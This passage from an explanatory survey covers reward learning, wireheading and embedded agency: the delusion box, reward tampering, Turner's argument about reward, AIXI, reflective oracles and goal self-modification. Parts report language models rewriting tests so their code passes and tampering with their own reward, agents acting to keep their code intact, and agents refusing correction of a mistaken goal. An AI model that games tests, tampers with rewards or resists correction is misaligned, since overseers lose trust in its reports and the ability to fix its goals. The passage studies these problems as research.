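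Here h is the lifetime history of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is its fitness, and the average is over the environments the agent might be placed in.

In one experiment, a Q-learner lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one was best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
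|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the learner was nearly always hungry. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although water did not directly contribute to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. But some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the learner didn't eat often enough.

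In another experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the learner's life, inside closed boxes. With the best reward function, a hungry learner received a reward of −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. It therefore practised opening boxes while they were still empty, which an observer might have called play, and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

We can't infer an animal's rewards from what helps it to reproduce. An animal may find water or play rewarding in itself, even if these rewards evolved only because they led to more food. The best reward also depends on the learner. A learner that already knew the rules and could plan perfectly wouldn't need a reward for opening empty boxes.

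Singh and colleagues chose a fitness function and searched for the reward function that scored best on it. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each simulated agent instead inherits a reward function from its parent. Births and deaths depend on the agents' age and energy, so no one has to choose a fitness function to rank them.

### Signals, goals or evidence

These experiments explain where an innate signal might come from, but not whether the animal pursues it. De Font-Reaulx compares three accounts of what reward corresponds to in people.

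Nativism identifies reward with the innate signals produced by things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. This fits TD learning well, because the same stimulus reliably produces the same signal. But if people also try to maximize these signals, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. People don't seem to live by this standard. They see compulsive scrolling on their phones as a problem, and can sometimes stop when they think about it.

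A nativist could use the experiment with the boxes to answer the complaint about science. If discovery is innately rewarding, a scientist doesn't have to be seeking food or sex. But a button that produced the same reward signal without any discovery would still be at least as good for her.

On the goal-based view, reward is achieving what a person wants for its own sake, which can be something as sophisticated as proving a theorem. This view has trouble explaining how anyone acquires such a goal. If people learn their ultimate goals, something must determine which goals are worth learning, but ultimate goals were supposed to determine that. Wanting to prove a theorem also works very differently from the taste of sugar.

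*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's goal produces both its states and its rewards. The origin of goals then matters even more, because an agent without a goal would have no states or rewards to learn one from.

Sripada suggests how innate rewards could lead to a new goal. For example, someone enjoys watching athletes and spending time with his father and friends. He does both at Detroit Lions games, so he becomes attached to the team, and its victories then produce reward signals themselves. This learned attachment has an innate basis.

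De Font-Reaulx defends a third account, evidentialism, which separates the two roles of reward. On this account, the innate signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind estimates this quantity and tries to maximize it. He compares the signal to light on the retina, which helps people judge how far away a tree is, although they are judging the distance, not the light. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, because the calorie count gives her further evidence about its value.

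### When sweetness is misleading

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of every transition. The agent never observes θ directly. It receives a signal o, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) b(θ)

It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a squirrel finds a new kind of berry, which is equally likely to have a basic value of 1 or 0. Valuable berries taste sweet 90% of the time and worthless ones 20% of the time. After one sweet berry, the estimated value rises from 0.5 to

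0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the squirrel knows that an experimenter has sprayed the berries with sweetener. The berries would taste sweet whatever their value, so the estimate should stay at 0.5. A TD learner that treats each sweet taste as a reward of 1 would raise its estimate anyway.

TD learning can still find the right values if the signal is correct on average for every transition. The ordinary model is the special case where the signal always equals basic value. In the berry example, a TD learner would value good berries at 0.9 and worthless ones at 0.2, which is slightly wrong but ranks them correctly. If the signal is systematically misleading, the learner can get even the ranking wrong. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mind whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar.

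The Bayesian squirrel does better because it knows how sweetness depends on basic value, but it could not have learned this from sweetness alone. If one squirrel treated sweetness as evidence of nourishment and another treated it as the value itself, they could taste the same berries and neither could tell from the tastes that it was wrong. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reports that learning is in general impossible when the reward depends on a state the agent can't perceive, even if the agent can't get permanently stuck. Evidentialism therefore needs some innate assumptions about what the signals indicate.

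It is also unclear what would make an estimate of basic value wrong. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy, but if nothing is, his signals can't mislead him about holiness the way an optical illusion misleads someone about distance. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that we can't fully identify a person's values with either the expected value of actions or the reward of outcomes.

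The accounts make different predictions. Suppose someone learns that her favourite soup appeals to her because a harmless additive acts directly on her brain. If she is pursuing the reward signal, she should want the soup as much as before, but if the signal was evidence of something else, she should want it less. The doughnut is a weaker test, because a nativist can say that the calories make her expect unpleasant signals later.

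An agent that treats rewards as evidence also has a reason to be cautious. In a forum comment, paul dfr suggests that an agent should avoid irreversible actions if it isn't sure its reward signals are accurate, because it might later discover that it was wrong about what was valuable.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what a very capable artificial agent would do with something like the nativist's button. The paper describes a delusion box that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent can program the box to change any observation before it reaches the agent.

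They consider four idealized agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments and is itself not computable:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Rewards | Gives itself the highest reward |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Produces those observations |
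| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its observations | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | What it can rule out about its environment | Avoids relying on it |

The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to try using it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent gives the box a probability of P of existing, and the agent would average r̄ per step if the box exists but goes unused. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since the agent can't average more than 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore try to use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5.

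The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world, whereas the reinforcement learner needs to change only its reward and can still observe everything else. This difference matters if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that the best reinforcement learner then acts exactly like an agent that cares only about keeping its code intact, because it can give itself the highest reward for as long as its code is unchanged. Their argument covers a simple case in which the only possible change replaces the agent with one that always takes the same action and gets no reward.

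By definition, all four agents maximize a function of their observations, so the argument doesn't show whether training would produce agents like them. The knowledge seeker avoids the box because it can't learn about the world from observations it made up, but it would be of little use to a designer who wanted it to do anything other than learn.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the world. A robot that wanted clean streets would then gain nothing by covering its camera, because it would know the litter was still there. De Font-Reaulx similarly argues that a rational agent that treats rewards as evidence wouldn't produce misleading evidence for itself.

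Both proposals need an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true of large errors, but an agent that searches for the plan with the highest estimated value will also tend to find plans whose value its model slightly overestimates. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) examines when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward process as a means to its ends, and how to design agents without such a reason.

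### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training with rewards will probably not produce an agent that mainly wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded. Such an agent would, for example, rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward.

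The squirrel that learned by REINFORCE shows that an agent can earn a lot of reward without aiming at it. Returns changed how often it buried a nut, but nothing in its policy represented a return.

Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, most of its processing is about trash and bins, so the training strengthens that processing. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has no established tendency to seek the button. If it now cares about putting trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

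Convergence theorems assume that an agent keeps trying every action, so they don't show that every agent must eventually learn to press its reward button. An agent that never presses the button may never learn to seek it, just as people can avoid becoming addicted to cocaine by never taking it, however rewarding it would be. A robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would be more likely to press it again, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands the consequences of pressing it.

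Another objection is that training selects whichever agent gets the most reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce people who want only that. Selection for reward also favours agents that pursue something that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is red, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward itself.

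This answer is weaker when training is varied. If some mazes contain red objects that give no reward, training will favour an agent that ignores them. Turner accepts that across many tasks, thoughts about reward might be reinforced more broadly than thoughts about mazes or sonnets. He adds that an agent that valued the rewarded activities themselves would do just as well. So the important question is how often training separates the reward from the activity the designer intended.

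Critics say that the argument covers too few agents. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting it to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, and he treats AIXI as an exception. An agent that predicts rewards and chooses the plan with the highest total seems to pursue reward. But as *Reward Function Design* points out, agents that plan ahead generally judge their plans by a learned value function, which can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. A squirrel that planned this way might cross a road for a wooden nut, pursuing what it had learned to value but getting no reward.

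The example of people doesn't clearly support either side. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat it and feel no pleasure. This suggests that they care about something like reward, though he doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward prediction error.

Turner also claims that reward isn't a measure of how good outcomes are, because its effect is to shape the agent. This is right about how training works, but a designer can still use rewards to state a problem and rank possible solutions, even if the trained agent ends up pursuing something else.

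### Evidence from language models

Turner's argument is less convincing for agents built from language models, which he had not yet analysed. His robot starts training with no idea of reward, whereas a language model has usually read about rewards and scoring before reinforcement learning begins. If it already produces thoughts about getting a high score, training can strengthen them.

Language models sometimes cheat on tests or look for the program that scores them, but this doesn't show that they pursue reward for its own sake. A model that rewrites a test so that its code passes might be pursuing reward, or might only be trying to make the test pass. Its written reasoning may not show which, because "this will get a higher reward" can loosely mean "this will do well".

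Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead it towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against a strong desire to tamper, but a model that pursues reward could still miss the opportunity, or hold back because it expects to be caught. A better test would offer the model, in many different situations, a clear choice between finishing a task and getting the reward without finishing it. The experimenters would also need to know what the model believed about the reward, since its choice would reveal little if it didn't expect to get one.

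Butlin (2026), in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, discusses whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. He points out that in model-free training, a network processes an input and produces an output before the reward changes its weights, so the reward can't affect how the network processed that input. A network can react to a past reward if a later input includes a record of it, as in algorithm distillation, which gives the network earlier observations, actions and rewards.

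Butlin also considers evidence that language models represent some things as good or bad, and that these representations affect which tasks they choose and whether they detect errors. The representations appear to come more from modelling a persona than from reinforcement learning. If this is right, a model's preferences may have little to do with its past rewards. But these early results don't show what much longer reinforcement learning would do.

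### Goals that come from a learning history

An agent can have goals even if it doesn't want reward. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs because of their effects over a whole episode of interaction.

AlexNet, a network trained to label pictures, doesn't meet this condition. Its trainers gave it the right label after each picture, and its answer didn't affect which picture came next. Its function is to label pictures, much as a heart's function is to pump blood, but it has no goal. A deep Q-network that learns to play a video game does have a goal. It can learn to make a move that earns nothing immediately because the move leads to a position from which it can score.

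Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by how it came to act as it does. He counts a Q-network as an agent even after its training has stopped, but not a second network that learned to copy the first from labelled examples, even if it makes exactly the same moves. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes both networks, because neither would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Butlin's distinction doesn't help predict the next move, but explaining why the first network gives up points early in the game requires looking at its training.

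Training a language model to predict the next word in existing text doesn't give it goals, since its predictions don't affect the text that follows. By the same test, a model trained on rewards for long tasks with tools could have goals, because its searches change what it reads next and the reward depends on the whole run.

These goals don't make the model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Butlin says his own account doesn't describe having a goal in mind. A network whose behaviour was shaped entirely by past rewards could still choose the task over the reward. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems that search ahead using a model of the environment are also capable of something like acting for reasons.

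### Responsibility with a fixed reward function

If past rewards explain an agent's actions, blaming the agent for them may seem unfair. Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can be truly responsible for its actions. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese.

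It also can't learn to prefer grapes. Learning changes the agent's values and policy, and the reward function determines which changes count as improvements. If biology or a designer gives an agent a bad reward function, the agent can't knowingly and competently do good instead, or correct the function by learning values. Sripada concludes that the agent isn't responsible for the bad things it does. His argument doesn't depend on determinism, and he regards it as an open question whether people are reinforcement learners of this kind.

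Giving the agent a larger world or some random choices doesn't solve the problem. Letting it learn its reward function doesn't either, because it would need a fixed higher-order reward function to determine which one to learn. With a more abstract reward, such as one for doing whatever morality requires, the agent could reason about its principles and improve them. But moral arguments would not influence an agent that started with a reward for doing whatever serves its own interests.

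Sripada also considers, and rejects, an analogy with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian can start with almost any beliefs and still reach the right ones with enough evidence, so perhaps an agent can start with any reward function and reach the right aims. He replies that the analogy matches up the wrong parts. Bayesian learning changes beliefs, so beliefs correspond to an agent's values and policy. The reward function corresponds to the standard that makes some beliefs more accurate than others, and this standard doesn't change.

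Evidentialism makes the analogy more plausible, because the agent has beliefs about what is valuable. Suppose it is 90% sure that cheese is valuable and grapes aren't, and gives the remaining 10% to the reverse. It then receives independent signals, each twice as likely if grapes are valuable. After three signals, the odds are still 9 to 8 in favour of cheese. After four, they are 16 to 9 in favour of grapes, so the agent knowingly switches to grapes.

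Sripada could reply that the agent still can't choose its target. De Font-Reaulx himself says that basic value never changes, only the agent's estimates of it. If basic value for one agent is fairness and for another its own advantage, more evidence will only make the second agent better at being selfish. Evidentialism therefore shows that an agent can overrule its innate signals, but not that it can change a bad target. If everyone's basic value were the same and bad people were mistaken about it, we could blame them for ignoring evidence that they were able to understand.

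A more doubtful step is the inference that an agent who cannot knowingly do otherwise is not responsible. Someone may be so honest that she could never knowingly accept a bribe, and most people would still give her credit for refusing one. By Sripada's reasoning, she deserves none if her honesty comes from a fixed reward function.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers another way to connect people with their actions. He argues that an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions by learning from how the world responds. On this account, the honest woman's refusal could be her own even though she never chose what she first found rewarding. But Räz describes a simple kind of agency that doesn't require reasons or intentions, so his account would need to be extended before it could justify praise or blame.

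## Describing an agent that predicts itself

Burying a nut helps a squirrel only if it digs the nut up later, so a squirrel that plans has to predict its own behaviour in winter. Two squirrels that raid each other's stores have a harder problem, because each has to predict an animal that is trying to predict it. The standard reinforcement learning model gives little help with either case because it separates the agent from everything the agent has to predict.

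### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, takes this separation to its limit. All it assumes about its environment is that some computer program could produce it. Demski and Garrabrant give this rule for its action at step k:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here o_k and r_k are the observation and reward that follow action a_k. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

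- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count for more.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that turn the actions a_1 to a_m into exactly these observations and rewards. A program that gets the past wrong drops out.
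- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step, m.
- The other sums average over what AIXI might observe, and each "max" picks the best action given what it will have observed by then.
- "Arg max" returns the action that comes out best now.

Suppose a machine has a red button and a green one, and only two programs fit the history. Under the 10-bit program, only red gives a reward of 1, and under the 12-bit program, only green does. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green, and AIXI presses red. If red gives no reward, the shorter program no longer fits the history, and AIXI presses green from then on.

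*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the agent that follows the optimal policy for a weighted mixture of environments. AIXI resembles the agent in the tiger game, except that the hidden state is the program that generates its environment.

### Outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

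Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. They call her an embedded agent. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. This makes it hard to say what choosing an action means, how she can model a world that doesn't fit in her head, why she should trust her future self, and how she can keep parts of herself from working against the rest. Demski and Garrabrant see these questions as aspects of one problem.

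AIXI's formula cannot represent some ordinary events. Suppose a robot that reasons like AIXI sees a hammer falling towards its processor. It could predict that its rewards will stop, but not that the blow will change how it chooses actions, because in the formula it picks the best action at every step up to the last, m.

### The missing hypothesis

AIXI considers only environments that can be written as a program q in the formula. No program can do what AIXI does, so these environments do not include a world that contains AIXI or a copy of it.

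This doesn't show that AIXI would do badly in such a world. If a program has a weight of 1/1024, AIXI assigns everything it observes at least 1/1024 of the probability that the program assigns. Over a million steps, that difference is small, so AIXI predicts almost as well as the best program, whatever the world is like. But if the other player is also AIXI, perhaps every program predicts that player badly.

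Guarantees about AIXI's actions need the stronger assumption, known as realizability, that the true environment is one of its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant say that without this assumption, nobody knows whether AIXI acts well. Its beliefs could swing between hypotheses forever, and its estimates of an average could be wrong by any amount.

### A grain of truth

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a version of this assumption in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because the other players are also choosing the best response to their own beliefs. So the set of policies each player considers possible must include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

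*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of policies that works for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each policy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or forever, but switches permanently to defecting if the other player defects.

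A player who is sure that the other will first defect in round 10 should start defecting in round 9. She then gets 4 and 1 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 1. "Cooperate until round 9" is also in the set, as is the best response to any other beliefs about the set. Two such players end up either cooperating for ever or both defecting from some round onwards.

The set stops working if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who might be facing tit for tat may want to be the first to cooperate again after a defection, and no policy in the set does that. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it reasons about.

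The players can't avoid the problem by running each other's programs. If each program starts by simulating the other, neither ever reaches a decision.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution, which they called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T, given input x, print 1 with a probability greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. It can answer at random if the probability is exactly p, and it also has some freedom in its answer if T might run for ever without printing anything.

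T can consult the oracle too, so someone could build a machine that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability z, the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − z.

- If 1 − z were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then z would be 1 and the machine would never print 1.
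- If 1 − z were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then z would be 0 and the machine would always print 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so z must be ½. The machine then prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the only time the oracle may answer at random.

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose an agent can go left or right, with values between 0 and 1. It describes a machine that prints 1 with probability

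(1 + value of left − value of right) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. If left is worth 0.8 and right 0.3, the probability is 0.75, so the answer is yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, and either action is optimal.

A computer with the oracle can therefore run the agent, and can also run a world that contains several such agents. If the agent's hypotheses are all the environments that such a computer can run, they include worlds with agents like itself, as well as every computable environment.

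### What the oracle makes possible

Kalai and Lehrer proved that a grain of truth is enough for players who know the rules of a repeated game to come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, provided each acts optimally on its beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that players with a reflective oracle meet these conditions. They acknowledge that the 2016 work had not fully formulated or proved this part correctly.

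Players who have to learn the rules can play badly even with a grain of truth. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a case where the first player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. The second could also win every round, by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Neither changes, because each began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring a reward of 0 for ever, which makes testing that belief seem too risky.

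Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players in a computable game do this, the chance that each is within any given margin of its best response approaches 1, even if they don't know the game's rules beforehand.

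An equilibrium may still be bad for every agent in it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling might not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that players like these can't generally learn an equilibrium. A rational player in matching pennies tosses a coin only if heads and tails have exactly the same value to her. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, the values will almost certainly differ. She will then stop tossing the coin, and a player who can predict her will exploit her.

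Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory covers only games a computer can describe, so it doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's treatment of machines that never print anything is also flexible enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection to the theorem, but the result depends heavily on the oracle, and a real player whose estimates are slightly off would have no oracle to make the values equal.

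Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate some reflective oracle. Its answers get closer and closer to the oracle's, but it can't determine when they are close enough. The agents also need unlimited computing time.

### The agent as part of the tape

A reflective agent can reason about other agents like itself, but its own action is still an input from outside the environment. In the most extreme model in Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, so other parts of the world can rewrite those bits like any others.

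In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that this definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can teach us much about intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of an imagined super-intelligent designer outside the universe, who chooses which agent to put inside. Emmy can't use the definition to decide what to do, because she can't step outside the universe to compare herself with other agents.

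### Predicting actions along with observations

Another approach is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Elliot Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI (2023) is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts, much as SARSA allows for the random moves that the walker beside the cliff will make later.

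Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set of policies that includes it. Kim and Lee also prove that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal in the long run, without some of the original proof's special assumptions. They find that even an agent with no model of its environment needs a grain of truth if it predicts its own returns, because those returns depend on its policy, and its policy depends on the predictions.

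*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so an agent's own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose such an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above against a copy of itself, and expects the copy to make the same choice with probability p. The expected reward is 3p for cooperating and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, for defecting, so the agent should cooperate if p is above two thirds. If it treated the copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting would be better by 1 whatever the copy did. The next section covers whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence in this way.

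The prior already gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because a program that describes two copies of one agent can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000 bits, while two copies of the same agent take only a few more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries information about its environment.

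In the first part of their theory, they assume a grain of truth and prove that the agents' predictions become correct and their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. The second part uses reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy the assumption. The equilibrium is subjective because an agent that always cooperates may never find out whether it was right about what would happen if it defected.

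### When joint prediction goes wrong

Wyeth and Hutter examine the simplest version of self-prediction, which uses no oracle. Their Joint AIXI predicts the whole history of actions, observations and rewards with a single mixture of programs.

The trouble is that a hypothesis can now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it is wrong about the environment. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and the reward is always the same number. Consider two hypotheses that start with equal weight:

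| Hypothesis | Probability of the action taken | Probability of the correct reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is random and the reward copies it | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| The action follows a pattern and the reward is random | 1 | ½ | ½ |

If the agent's actions do follow the pattern, the weights of both hypotheses halve at every step, so the agent never learns that the reward copies its action. After seeing its action, it always gives the correct reward a probability of only two thirds. AIXI, which weights hypotheses only by how well they predict observations and rewards, would favour the correct hypothesis by 1,024 to 1 after ten steps.

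Joint AIXI has many more hypotheses, including one that predicts both the pattern and the reward correctly, so it would learn in this example. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions that no program can produce, its model doesn't even learn that the reward copies the action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls towards 0, while the probability AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number.

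Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another symbol. Rescaling them to add up to 1 is a small change that lets the model learn any deterministic environment that a program can produce, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is still open.

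The proof relies on actions chosen to make Joint AIXI's model of the world fail, and Joint AIXI might never take those actions. The proof therefore shows that the model can fail, but not that an agent using it would behave badly.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that knows its own action in advance faces a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the ten, it assigns a probability of 0 to taking the five. Its expected reward given that it takes the five is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

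An agent that uses logic instead of probability can do worse. Suppose it spends a long time looking for a proof of how much money each choice brings. If it finds a proof that the five brings more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five.
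2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. The agent's own reasoning can establish all this. It can therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
5. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So S has a proof.

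The agent finds the proof if it searches for long enough, and it takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is correct. The agent's mistake is to base its choice on "if I take the ten, I get 0", which is true only because the agent won't take the ten.

An agent can avoid dividing by 0 if it is slightly uncertain about its own actions, but its estimates may still be misleading. Some uncertainty is reasonable, since no agent can be sure that its hardware will work, and Joint AIXI, for example, gives every action some positive probability. But Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because the damage would make it insane, so its estimate is well defined but gives no information about where the right-hand road leads.

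The agent could instead force itself to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would soon learn that the ten-dollar bill is worth 10. This works in many cases, but an action can have different consequences as a rare accident than as a habit. An employer who can read an applicant's character might forgive a single random theft but would not hire a habitual thief. The next section covers worlds that respond to an agent's policy in this way, such as Newcomb's problem.

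People have no trouble taking the ten. When asked what would happen if they took the five, they might say they would have to be blind to do it, but they would still expect to get only five dollars. An MDP gets the same result by specifying the consequences of every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes. The modeller can supply these consequences from outside, but Emmy has to work them out for herself. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody yet knows how to describe in general what people do when they get this right.

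### Would an agent rewrite its goal?

An embedded agent could also change its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models this by giving each action two parts. One part affects the environment, and the other sets the agent's next policy or its next utility function.

Suppose a robot's goal is to collect nuts. If it keeps this goal, it will collect 10 nuts. If it changes its goal to collecting pebbles, it will collect 100 pebbles and no nuts. Its choice depends on how it judges the future:

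| How the robot judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 10 | 0 | Keep |
| By whatever goal it will have later | 10 | 100 | Change |
| By its present goal, but expecting to go on collecting nuts | 10 | 10 | Either |

The robot in the first row scores all later steps with u_t, its utility function at step t. The robot in the second row scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step. A reinforcement learner that can rewrite the source of its rewards is in the same position as the second robot if it maximizes the rewards it will actually receive. Rewriting the source increases those rewards, as using the delusion box does.

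*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent like the one in the first row won't change its utility function or its discounting. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Under this rule, the robot in the third row also keeps its goal, but an offer of one nut is enough to make it change. With the offer, it expects 11 nuts instead of 10, so it accepts. It then collects only pebbles and ends up with one nut.

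Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about agents that look for proofs that a change would help them. Such an agent rewrites its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present one. This still allows it to change its goal in some cases. If the robot would otherwise collect only 10 nuts, and a trader offered it 15 to become a pebble collector, accepting would serve its present goal better.

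An agent that judges changes to its goal by its present goal also preserves mistakes in that goal. If the designer meant the robot to collect pebbles but wrote "nuts" by accident, the robot has the same reason to refuse the correction as to refuse any other change. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem called corrigibility.

An agent that keeps its goal may still want to become more capable, and then it has to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict in detail. People often do this. Someone visiting a new city, for example, plans her route but leaves the individual steps to her later self. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways a formal version of this trust can fail. An agent that trusts its later self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, for reasons connected with Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts its later self for no reason can put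 off a task forever, because it always expects to do it later. The results that avoid both failures cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any option above a certain threshold.

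## Describing a world that responds to the agent's policy

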